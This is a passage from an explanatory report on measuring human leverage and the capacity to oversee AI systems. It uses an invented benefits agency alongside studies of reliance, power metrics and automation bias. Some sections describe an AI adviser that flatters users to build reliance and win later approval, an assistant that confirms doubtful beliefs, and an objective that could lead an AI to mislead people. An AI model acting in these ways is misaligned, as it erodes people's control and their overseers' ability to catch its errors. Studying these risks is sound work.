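Counting decisions also requires judgment, though it looks easier than imagining a strike. The reviewers can properly check 50,000 of the 100,000 decisions a month, so a manager might put the human share at 0.5. But if they change only 1,000 of the drafts they check, another manager could argue that the human share is 0.01. The share also depends on which decisions count as consequential. If the reviewers spend their time on small claims that account for a tenth of the money, the share weighted by money is at most 0.1.

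A count also misses whoever sets the options. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) connects AI advice to older theories of power, including Bachrach and Baratz's 1962 argument that some people exercise power by keeping options from being considered. A reviewer who picks between two outcomes listed by the AI counts as the decision-maker, even if the AI left out the option the reviewer would have preferred.

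A low share of human decisions can also mislead. Someone who leaves their tax return to an accountant makes almost none of the decisions in it but can dismiss the accountant tomorrow. Decision share measures how much people delegate, and delegation reduces their leverage only to the extent that they can't take the decisions back. So anyone using decision share would also need to know how quickly the agency could return to human decisions, which again depends on reviewers and their skills.

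### Responsiveness

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. Responsiveness expresses this as a slope. Suppose the agency's managers decide that it should approve 10 more of every 100 doubtful claims, and approvals rise by 6, so responsiveness appears to be 0.6. If a court ruling in the same month would have raised approvals by 4 anyway, the managers caused only 2 of the 6, and responsiveness is 0.2. Dahl's definition is hard to apply because nobody directly observes what would have happened anyway.

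Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to estimate responsiveness for a whole country in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, they estimated what middle-income and high-income people wanted and checked whether each change happened within about four years. After they controlled for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on whether a change happened.

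Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and affluent people wanted the same thing on about nine in ten. Where the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more often, about 53 percent of the time. Both findings are compatible with middle-income people usually getting what they want. The dispute is over whether they get it because they want it, and fewer than 200 of the questions help to settle that. This matters for AI because an outcome that matches people's wishes by coincidence lasts only as long as whoever has the influence agrees with them.

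Responsiveness is also a poor measure of leverage when the system itself shapes people's preferences, and better data can't fix this. In 1974 Steven Lukes argued that power includes shaping what people want. If AI systems gradually change what claimants expect from the agency, outcomes could match claimants' wishes perfectly while claimants have no influence at all.

### Guaranteed value

Oberman's own definition avoids both the hypothetical strike and the survey. The paper considers an AI that can only give advice. The person who receives it is always free to ignore it and carries out every action, so their decision share is 1. Yet they may follow the advice without thinking, and Oberman tracks the fraction of their behaviour that does so. Call this reliance, e. It changes from one round of advice to the next:

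e(t+1) = (1 − d) × e(t) + n × (1 − e(t))

Here d is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and n is how strongly the advice builds new reliance. The factor (1 − e) is included because only behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice can start to follow it.

Suppose n is 0.06 and d is 0.02, and that one round is a week at the agency. A new reviewer starts with e = 0. After one week e is 0.06. After two it is 0.98 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.115. It reaches about 0.42 after ten weeks and 0.61 after twenty. Growth stops when the amount that fades equals the amount that is new:

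d × e = n × (1 − e), so e = n ÷ (n + d) = 0.06 ÷ 0.08 = 0.75

The final level of reliance depends only on the ratio of n to d, while how quickly reliance approaches that level depends on their sum. With n = 0.006 and d = 0.002, reliance also ends at 0.75, but it takes about 86 weeks to get halfway there instead of about 8. An agency that watched its reviewers for two months could easily mistake slow growth for a low final level.

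Oberman imagines a game to get from reliance to power. The person chooses the best plan they can make without using the advice, and the adviser then sends whatever messages would hurt that plan most. What the person still gets is their guaranteed value. In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard one. An adviser who always pushes the easy one succeeds with probability e, so the guaranteed value is 1 − e per round. At e = 0.75, the person is guaranteed 0.25 per round.

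Reliance meets the criteria that leverage did not. It has a unit (a fraction of behaviour), a zero, a maximum and two named flows, and it keeps its level if both flows stop. So even under this definition, leverage is calculated from a stock and is not a stock itself. A modeller would treat reliance, e, as the stock and calculate guaranteed value, 1 − e, from it.

The most debatable part of the measure is its use of the worst case. Suppose a kind adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person gets the full value of 1 every round, but at e = 0.75 the guarantee is still 0.25. Oberman defends this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, which counts exposure to someone's arbitrary power as a loss even if they never use it. A reader who cares only about results will think that the measure exaggerates the loss. Oberman allows for this in a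 separate index of total loss, which adds the harm already done to the guarantee lost, then subtracts a credit for an adviser who actually helps, and comes to zero for the kind adviser.

The model also makes two simplifications that bias the agency's estimated loss in opposite directions. First, it assumes a person either obeys the advice or ignores it. A reviewer who reads a draft, spots something odd and forms a different view has more power than the equation allows, so the model overstates the loss. Second, it holds the person's unaided ability constant. If reviewers lose the skill to judge a case alone, they could also achieve less without the AI, and e does not include that decline.

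The growth rate n is also not fixed. In Oberman's model, the adviser earns approval from the user, and users who already rely on it approve slightly more. Flattering or engaging messages get slightly less approval at first because they are less useful, but they build reliance that increases approval later. Whether the later gain outweighs the initial loss depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, an adviser whose influence resets after every session never builds reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. Measuring e only at launch therefore puts no useful limit on how much control people later lose. A permanent cap on reliance does limit how much of the guarantee they lose, and short sessions remove the reason to build reliance, but neither reverses what earlier advice has already changed.

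### Other formal measures of power

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, since the person has their own. It should measure steering rather than luck. Its zero and maximum should each have a clear meaning. And it should support subtraction, to show how much power a person has lost.

The best-known formal measure in AI safety is POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). It is the value an agent could expect to achieve from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. Oberman objects that the result depends on which goals are included and how they are weighted, and that the measure mixes control with luck. As a simplified example of the second problem, suppose each possible future has a random worth between 0 and 1. Someone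 choosing among three futures can expect 0.75, someone choosing between two can expect 0.67, and someone with no choice can still expect 0.5.

Empowerment, from a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If each of four buttons leads to a different result, the person has 2 bits of empowerment, and if all four lead to the same result, the person has none. Empowerment measures steering without needing a list of goals. Oberman objects that it has no connection to what the person cares about. A claimant who can choose between four wordings of a refusal letter has more empowerment (2 bits) than one who can choose whether the agency pays the rent (1 bit).

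Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power in terms of goals without assuming which ones a person has. For every goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, square it, add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes that can each be reached with probability ½, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. The measure also accounts for human error, so adding more options than people can handle lowers their power.

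Of these measures, theirs comes closest to what a modeller of human leverage wants, but it can give different scores to people who are equally powerless. In the 2025 version, a person who can't influence anything scores 0 if their fate is certain, but −3 bits if eight outcomes are equally likely whatever they do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) changes the definition so that power can't fall below zero. The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides up goals. A claimant who can choose between being paid and not being paid has 1 bit of power. Splitting "paid" into "paid by transfer" and "paid by cheque" raises this to 1.58 bits, though few people would say the claimant has become 58 percent more powerful.

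Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue rather than a statistic for governments. They tested it in a small grid world, where a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door for a person and move out of the way in all five training runs. They also list undesirable behaviour that the same objective could produce, such as misleading people about each other's intentions when that helps them coordinate. Nobody has the model needed to calculate the measure for a real society, which would have to include everything each person could do and how everyone else would respond.

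We can sometimes say that someone has lost power without using a formula. Oberman compares the sets of futures that two people could bring about. If one person's set contains the other's, that person has at least as much power on any sensible measure. Often neither set contains the other, as when one person is rich but housebound and the other is poor but can travel. So "the reviewers have less leverage than last year" can be true whatever the formula, provided they have lost options and gained none, but the claim that their leverage has halved always depends on how somebody chose to weigh the options.

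### The proxies for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators of human leverage, because nobody can stage a national strike to measure how much an economy needs its people. Each indicator most closely matches a different definition of leverage.

Labour's share of GDP, estimated at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, is a proxy for the leverage people have from being able to withdraw their labour. Firms pay people because they need them, so a falling share suggests that firms need them less. But employers can keep paying people after the need has fallen. The agency's 200 reviewers draw full salaries even though a strike would stop only a tenth of its decisions. The share also doesn't measure the leverage people have through voting, and it reveals very little about whether income from assets is widespread or goes to a few families.

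Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. That would require separating an AI system's contribution from that of its users and owners, and the figure would still not show who directs the system. Prices can also distort the share. If the agency switched to an AI that cost a tenth as much, AI's share of its spending would drop even though AI still drafted every decision.

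The proportion of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems is a measure of decision share and has the same problems. A board that approves every AI recommendation unchanged could report a proportion of zero. Another proposed measure, the complexity of legislation, is meant to show whether people can still understand the law well enough to change it. But a statute may be long because it protects tenants in detail, and a two-page statute may leave every detail to an automated system. The proposed measure closest to responsiveness is how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, but the paper gives no formula for it.

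These indicators also don't distinguish between two kinds of loss that Kulveit and colleagues separate. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If an economy grows tenfold while the share that people direct falls from 1 to 0.2, they direct twice as much output as before. A share can measure only relative disempowerment. To measure absolute disempowerment, a modeller needs a level, such as how much food and housing an ordinary household could still get.

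### What conversations with AI show

The largest direct measurement of AI's effect on people's control over their own lives is of individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest.

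The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the AI had enthusiastically confirmed a doubtful belief. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

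The ratings are less exact than these percentages make them seem. On a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. But that test treats a "mild" and a "moderate" rating of the same conversation as agreement, even though only one of them would count toward the 8 percent figure. Screening also missed about 10 percent of the relevant conversations.

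Among conversations on which users had left feedback, potential disempowerment at the moderate or severe level became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI, its users or the people who leave feedback had changed. Users also rated conversations at those levels more favorably than average. That fits Oberman's assumption that reliance earns approval, although the study did not test it.

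Such rates don't measure human leverage. Sharma and colleagues say that they measure outcomes, not capacities. Someone who lets an AI write their comment on a planning proposal can still write the next one themselves. The rates can also miss a loss of leverage, since a citizen can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in a country whose government no longer needs to listen. And the rates are per conversation, so one person who talks to an AI all day counts for more than a hundred people who talk to it once a week.

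The effect on society depends on whether people's errors go in the same direction, so even a perfect count of people wouldn't be enough. Suppose the agency's reviewers get 2,500 of their 50,000 monthly checks wrong. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally likely, they mostly cancel out, and the total number of approvals is typically off by about 50. If all the reviewers follow a draft that leans towards refusal, the total is off by 2,500, even though the error rate per reviewer is the same.

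### Who holds the leverage

Leverage doesn't add up across people either. The 10,000 decisions that stop in the full strike need a human, and 40 reviewers could handle them at 250 proper checks each. If 160 reviewers strike and the other 40 work only on those cases, every decision still goes out. Any group of up to 160 reviewers therefore has a leverage of 0, while all 200 together have a leverage of 0.1.

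Mohseni proves a general version of this. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on them as a whole. A group has leverage if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Examples are a union with no strike-breakers and a company that controls the supply of chips. In a calculated example, a small group with this kind of control stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans. Everyone else starts much earlier to need either the AI or the small group to care about them.

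An AI that increases one person's power can reduce somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in simulated grid worlds to maximise one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued other goals. Compared with an assistant that was not trying to help, the trained one lowered the bystander's empowerment in between 27 and 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the set-up. The rate changed a lot with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. These are toy worlds, and the bystander never adapts or pushes back, so the percentages don't carry over to offices or cities. Still, anyone measuring only the user's power would have counted the assistance as a success.

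Anyone who reduces a whole population's power to a single figure has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The 0 to 1 score for human agency in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Heitzig and Potham make their choice explicit. Each person with W bits of power adds 2 to the power of −W to a total that the AI tries to keep low. Two people with 1 bit each add 0.5, for a total of 1. If one of them loses their last choice and drops to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1, so the total rises above 1 however much power the other gains. An average would instead improve if the other person gained more than 1 bit. The data don't determine which rule to use, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about the choice.

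For the agency, it makes more sense to report leverage separately for each group, because automation can raise one group's leverage while lowering another's. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not challenge authority out of personal conviction as human officials might. An AI that followed instructions exactly could raise the managers' responsiveness from 0.2 to 0.9 in the same year that the reviewers' withdrawal leverage fell from 0.1 to 0. Claimants whose appeals used to succeed because a reviewer took their side would notice only the reviewers' loss of leverage.

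## Defining and measuring institutional, oversight and civic competence

Any formula for the reviewers' leverage at the benefits agency depends on how well they can judge a case. To model a whole society, a modeller would also need to know how well institutions do their work and how well citizens can take part in public life. Researchers have tried to measure all three kinds of competence, but only oversight capacity has anything like a physical unit.

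### Cases checked and errors caught

Oversight capacity is the number of cases reviewers can check per month at a stated detection rate, which is the share of errors in those cases that they catch. The agency's 200 reviewers can each check 250 cases a month, or 50,000 in total. If one AI draft in ten is wrong (another invented figure), the checked cases contain 5,000 errors.

errors caught = cases checked × share of drafts that are wrong × detection rate

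If an agency's reviewers check 50,000 items a month and 5,000 of them contain errors, the reviewers catch 4,000 errors at a detection rate of 0.8 and 1,000 at a rate of 0.2. The monthly report shows 50,000 checks either way. If the agency's standard is 0.8 and its reviewers achieve 0.2, that count doesn't show how many checks they could complete while meeting the standard.

The standard also has to limit how often reviewers spoil drafts that were right. Signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to AI-assisted decisions, separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct drafts (d′) from the amount of evidence they want before acting (c):

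d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A false alarm is a reviewer's change to a correct draft. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Suppose one group of reviewers catches 80 percent of errors and changes 20 percent of correct drafts, while a second group catches 50 percent and changes 5 percent. Their d′ is almost the same, 1.68 and 1.64, but c is 0 for the first group and 0.82 for the second. The first group catches more errors because it acts on weaker evidence.

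Out of 5,000 wrong drafts and 45,000 correct ones, the first group would fix 4,000 of the wrong drafts and spoil 9,000 of the correct ones. The second would fix 2,500 and spoil 2,250. If the agency judged the groups by detection rate alone, it would promote the first, even though that group would spoil more drafts than it fixed.

The unit also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error can act on it. A reviewer who needs two signatures to change a draft may find errors and let them go. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the risk, control over their own state (they aren't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job.

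The review capacity an agency needs also depends on the AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test, READY, of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. An agency making 100,000 decisions a month would need 9,600 more checks each month with the first system, a difference it could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

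### What counts as a check

At 250 cases a month, an agency reviewer who works 150 hours has about 36 minutes per case. Real checks can be much shorter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) studies the US food-benefit programme SNAP, where some states have experienced staff review cases before paying benefits. In one state, staff took under 5 minutes per case to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 7.5 minutes per case, the agency's 200 reviewers could check 240,000 cases a month in the same working hours, and its load would fall from 2 to about 0.4.

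Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumes that a 10-minute review of one part of a case has a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors in it, and that reviewing an error flagged by AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. Nobody had measured how many errors such short checks catch, so both numbers are guesses rather than measurements of oversight. The study varies them and finds that its cost comparison holds up, which is a reasonable way to use guesses.

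SNAP measures final errors carefully. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The agency could use such an audit to estimate how many of its drafts are wrong. The audit would also find errors that no reviewer could have seen, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. So a detection rate needs a stated denominator, either all errors or only those visible in the file.

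### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known errors and count how many of them people find. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the scans of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and airports use the results to identify officers who miss too many of the images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The agency could add drafts with known mistakes to its reviewers' queues and withdraw them before anyone receives a wrong decision.

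Planted errors have to look like real ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images, 24 percent showed artefacts and 26 percent showed unrealistic scenarios. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes may score well and still miss a real bomb. Planting also makes errors more common, and people find rare targets harder to spot, so the test may overstate detection where real errors are rare.

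Individual scores are noisy too. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 78 percent. If all 200 reviewers get 20 planted errors each, the agency can estimate its overall rate to within about 2 points. It can therefore measure its capacity within a month, long before it can rank its staff fairly.

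Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used planted errors to test people who supervise an AI coding agent. The 36 participants, who could all program in Python, each completed six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). The rate ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the tester plants.

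Timing also mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests a problem for any agency that tells reviewers immediately when they miss a planted error. The feedback may be good training, but the next few results would then measure reviewers' heightened alertness rather than their usual performance.

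Reviewers' assessments of their own work are no substitute for measuring their performance. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve.

### Override rates and time per case

Most agencies already record how often staff change what a system proposes. Suppose reviewers change 1,000 of the 50,000 drafts they check, an override rate of 2 percent. They may have caught every error if 2 percent of the drafts were wrong, but at most a fifth of the errors if 10 percent were wrong. In either case, they may have changed only correct drafts and caught no errors. A low override rate can result from an excellent AI, inattentive staff or both, and only an audit or a planted-error test can distinguish these cases.

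A high override rate isn't reassuring either. In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. Participants overrode the advice in 45 percent of cases with either system, and their overrides didn't stop the discrimination.

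Override rates become more useful when somebody knows the right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The researchers calculated two rates, which they took from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

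- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the physician switched. This was 110 of 171, or 64.3 percent.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the physician held firm. This was 31 of 48, or 64.6 percent.

Good overseers score near 100 percent on both accepting correct AI outputs and overriding incorrect ones. People who accept everything score 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second. A raw override rate would not separate the two measures, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides together.

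Reversal rates, the share of decisions overturned on appeal, have a different fault in that they miss errors nobody appeals. Claimants who are overpaid have little reason to appeal, and those wrongly refused appear in the figures only if they know how to appeal and have the energy to do so. An agency's reversal rate could therefore fall because its decisions improved or because claimants gave up appealing.

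Time per case is easy to log, and it can show that a check was impossible. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. But a longer time doesn't prove a better check. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to fix a defect once found.

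Speed and confidence can also improve while detection stays the same. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that tracked only time and staff satisfaction would have judged the interface a success.

### How well people catch AI errors

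The evidence closest to the invented agency comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question test on SNAP rules. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49 percent right. The others saw a suggestion with each question, presented as a chatbot's, and the researchers controlled how many were correct. With nearly perfect suggestions, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points.

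On the questions that allowed a fair comparison, caseworkers got 38 percent right without a suggestion, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 75 percent to about 30. The correlation between perceived and actual chatbot accuracy was 0.04, so the caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. They also ignored a good deal of correct advice, and on hard questions they got only 65 percent right even when all their suggestions were correct. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so nobody could have detected these effects from a time log.

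These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims, and they told the researchers that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Doctors working in their own field did better in the study by Chanda and colleagues, where overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But whether they resisted wrong advice depended on how well supported it looked. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources backed the AI's wrong answer, and in 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to back it.

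Training people about AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received AI recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the doctors who received recommendations without planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points.

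Experience helps more, but it does not fully protect people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced.

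Some evidence is more encouraging. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many studies reporting strong over-reliance had used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 child protection cases, giving staff an algorithm's support as they decided which reports to investigate. Staff did not mechanically follow the algorithm, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 percent. Unlike the laboratory studies, the trial could measure the joint result of people and algorithm in real work, but it did not produce a detection rate that the agency could use in a model.

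The agency can't take its reviewers' catch rate directly from the results above, which range from about 0.2, for caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion, to about 0.65, for doctors who already had the right answer, and don't measure quite the same thing. A first simulation could use that whole range, with reviewers catching between 1,000 and 3,250 of the 5,000 errors each month. How the rate changes as reviewers get busier is also unknown.

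### Institutional competence and the trouble with results

Political scientists study the institutional competence of whole governments as state capacity. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), define state capacity as the ability of state institutions to implement official goals effectively. This leaves the choice of goals to the government, so a state that chooses not to run railways isn't incapable for lacking them. They distinguish the capacity to raise revenue, to keep order and to administer, and they use 21 indicators to estimate a yearly score for 177 countries between 1960 and 2015. Their statistical model treats capacity as a hidden variable that every indicator partly reflects. The score has no unit and places countries relative to one another.

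The indicators don't always match the definition. Researchers often use tax revenue as a share of GDP as an indicator of capacity, because collecting tax is hard. But Denmark collects a much larger share than the United States mainly because Danish governments chose to tax and spend more. Indicators like this underrate capable governments that choose to do less.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators include a measure of government effectiveness, based on how experts and business people perceive public services, the civil service and policy-making. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in *Growth and Governance* (2007) that such ratings partly reflect recent economic performance, because people who see growth infer that the government must be competent.

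Judging competence directly by results has two problems. Francis Fukuyama, in *What Is Governance?* (2013), objected that results such as pupils' test scores depend on much besides the government. In a simulation, results are also usually what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose an agency's competence is defined as the share of its decisions that are correct, 0.9, and the model then predicts correct decisions from competence. It will reproduce 0.9 perfectly because that number was its input, so the fit is not evidence that the model is right.

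Defining competence as the share of correct decisions causes problems when conditions change. If a new housing law makes claims harder and the share drops to 0.8, competence has fallen under this definition, even though the same 200 reviewers know everything they knew before. The model will then favour retraining them when they may only need more time per case. Results can still serve as evidence of competence if the modeller estimates it from one year or type of claim and uses it to predict results for another, because that prediction can be wrong.

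SNAP is a current example of a results measure with financial consequences. A state's payment error rate is the dollars it overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 percent or above will have to pay at least 5 percent of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood notes that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid this payment. Either step would reduce what the state owes without making its caseworkers better at their jobs. The rate also includes errors caused by applicants who left out information.

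Giving institutions in different countries the same task makes their competence easier to compare. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and colleagues posted letters to non-existent businesses in 159 countries and recorded whether the letters came back and how long they took. All the countries had agreed to the same international rule on returning undeliverable mail, so differences in policy could not explain missing letters. The measure is limited because a country with a good post office may still have an incompetent tax authority.

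The agency could have its reviewers decide the same 100 invented claims twice a year, with a fixed time limit for each. A panel would agree on the correct answers in advance. A score of 0.5 would mean the reviewers got half the standard claims right, and an increase in hard cases in their regular work would not affect it. The score would measure the reviewers' judgement but not failures in the rest of the organisation, such as lost files or payment system crashes.

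### Civic competence

The third kind, civic competence, is the knowledge, skills and dispositions that members of the public need to take part in public life. For the agency's claimants, it includes being able to read a refusal and tell when it is wrong, and knowing where to appeal.

Bryony Hoskins and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a Civic Competence Composite Indicator in 2008. It uses data from a 1999 international study of 14-year-olds and has four parts: knowledge of democratic institutions, attitudes to participation, citizenship values and values of social justice. The knowledge questions have right answers, while the other three parts record what pupils say they believe or intend. Combining the four into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each, as with any composite index.

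The parts of civic competence don't always move together. In the 2016 round of the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study, pupils with more civic knowledge were more likely to expect to vote as adults but less likely to expect to join a party or campaign for one. Hoskins, Janmaat and Villalba found in *Learning citizenship through social participation outside and inside school* (2012) that discussing politics with parents and friends was associated with better results on citizenship measures, while the amount of citizenship teaching had a much weaker link. These are correlations, and families that discuss politics differ in other ways too.

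A score for 14-year-olds is also a poor guide to the civic competence of current voters. In a stock-and-flow model, it describes the inflow to the electorate. If people vote for about 60 years, one year's school leavers make up roughly a sixtieth of the electorate, so even a large improvement in schools would take decades to show.

Researchers have long used survey questions to measure adults' political efficacy, the sense that one's political action can make a difference. Campbell, Gurin and Miller introduced the idea in *The Voter Decides* (1954). Later researchers split it into internal efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand and take part in politics, and external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like them. Higher efficacy makes people more likely to vote, and participation also affects efficacy. Steven Finkel (1985) used surveys that followed the same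 Americans over several years and found that taking part strengthened their belief that government responds.

Efficacy questions measure beliefs about competence, which can differ greatly from actual competence. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their actual performance across 22 meta-analyses covering many kinds of skill. Self-ratings therefore account for about 8 percent of the variance in performance. *Partisanship, Political Knowledge, and the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Anson, 2018) found that people who did badly on a political knowledge test tended to overrate themselves, and that reminding them of party loyalties made some of them even more confident.

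Tests of civic knowledge can also mismeasure competence. *The Knowledge Gap* (Mondak and Anderson, 2004) attributes about half of American men's lead over women on political knowledge questions to men's greater readiness to guess where women said they didn't know. A short quiz about office-holders may also be a poor measure of whether somebody could challenge a wrong decision about their rent.

Almost no instruments exist for measuring the public's ability to oversee AI. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) proposes treating oversight as a capacity that schools and adult education can develop in everyone, but its measuring instruments are still in development. In the meantime, the agency could adapt the planted-error test for claimants by showing a sample of them a mock refusal containing one clear mistake and recording how many find it and know what to do next.

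| Quantity | Definition | Best available measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight capacity | How many decisions of a stated kind humans can check to a stated standard in a given time | Cases checked per month, with detection and false alarm rates from planted errors | Errors that leave no trace in the file; whether reviewers can act on what they find |
| Institutional competence | How well an institution can carry out the tasks it is charged with | For states, Hanson and Sigman's capacity score; for one agency, a fixed set of test claims | The score has no unit and may reflect policy choices; test claims miss failures outside the reviewers' work |
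| Civic competence | The knowledge, skills and dispositions people need to take part in public life | Knowledge tests, with efficacy questions reported separately | Most large tests cover pupils; neither instrument shows whether people can contest a real decision |

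## Combining several indicators into one index

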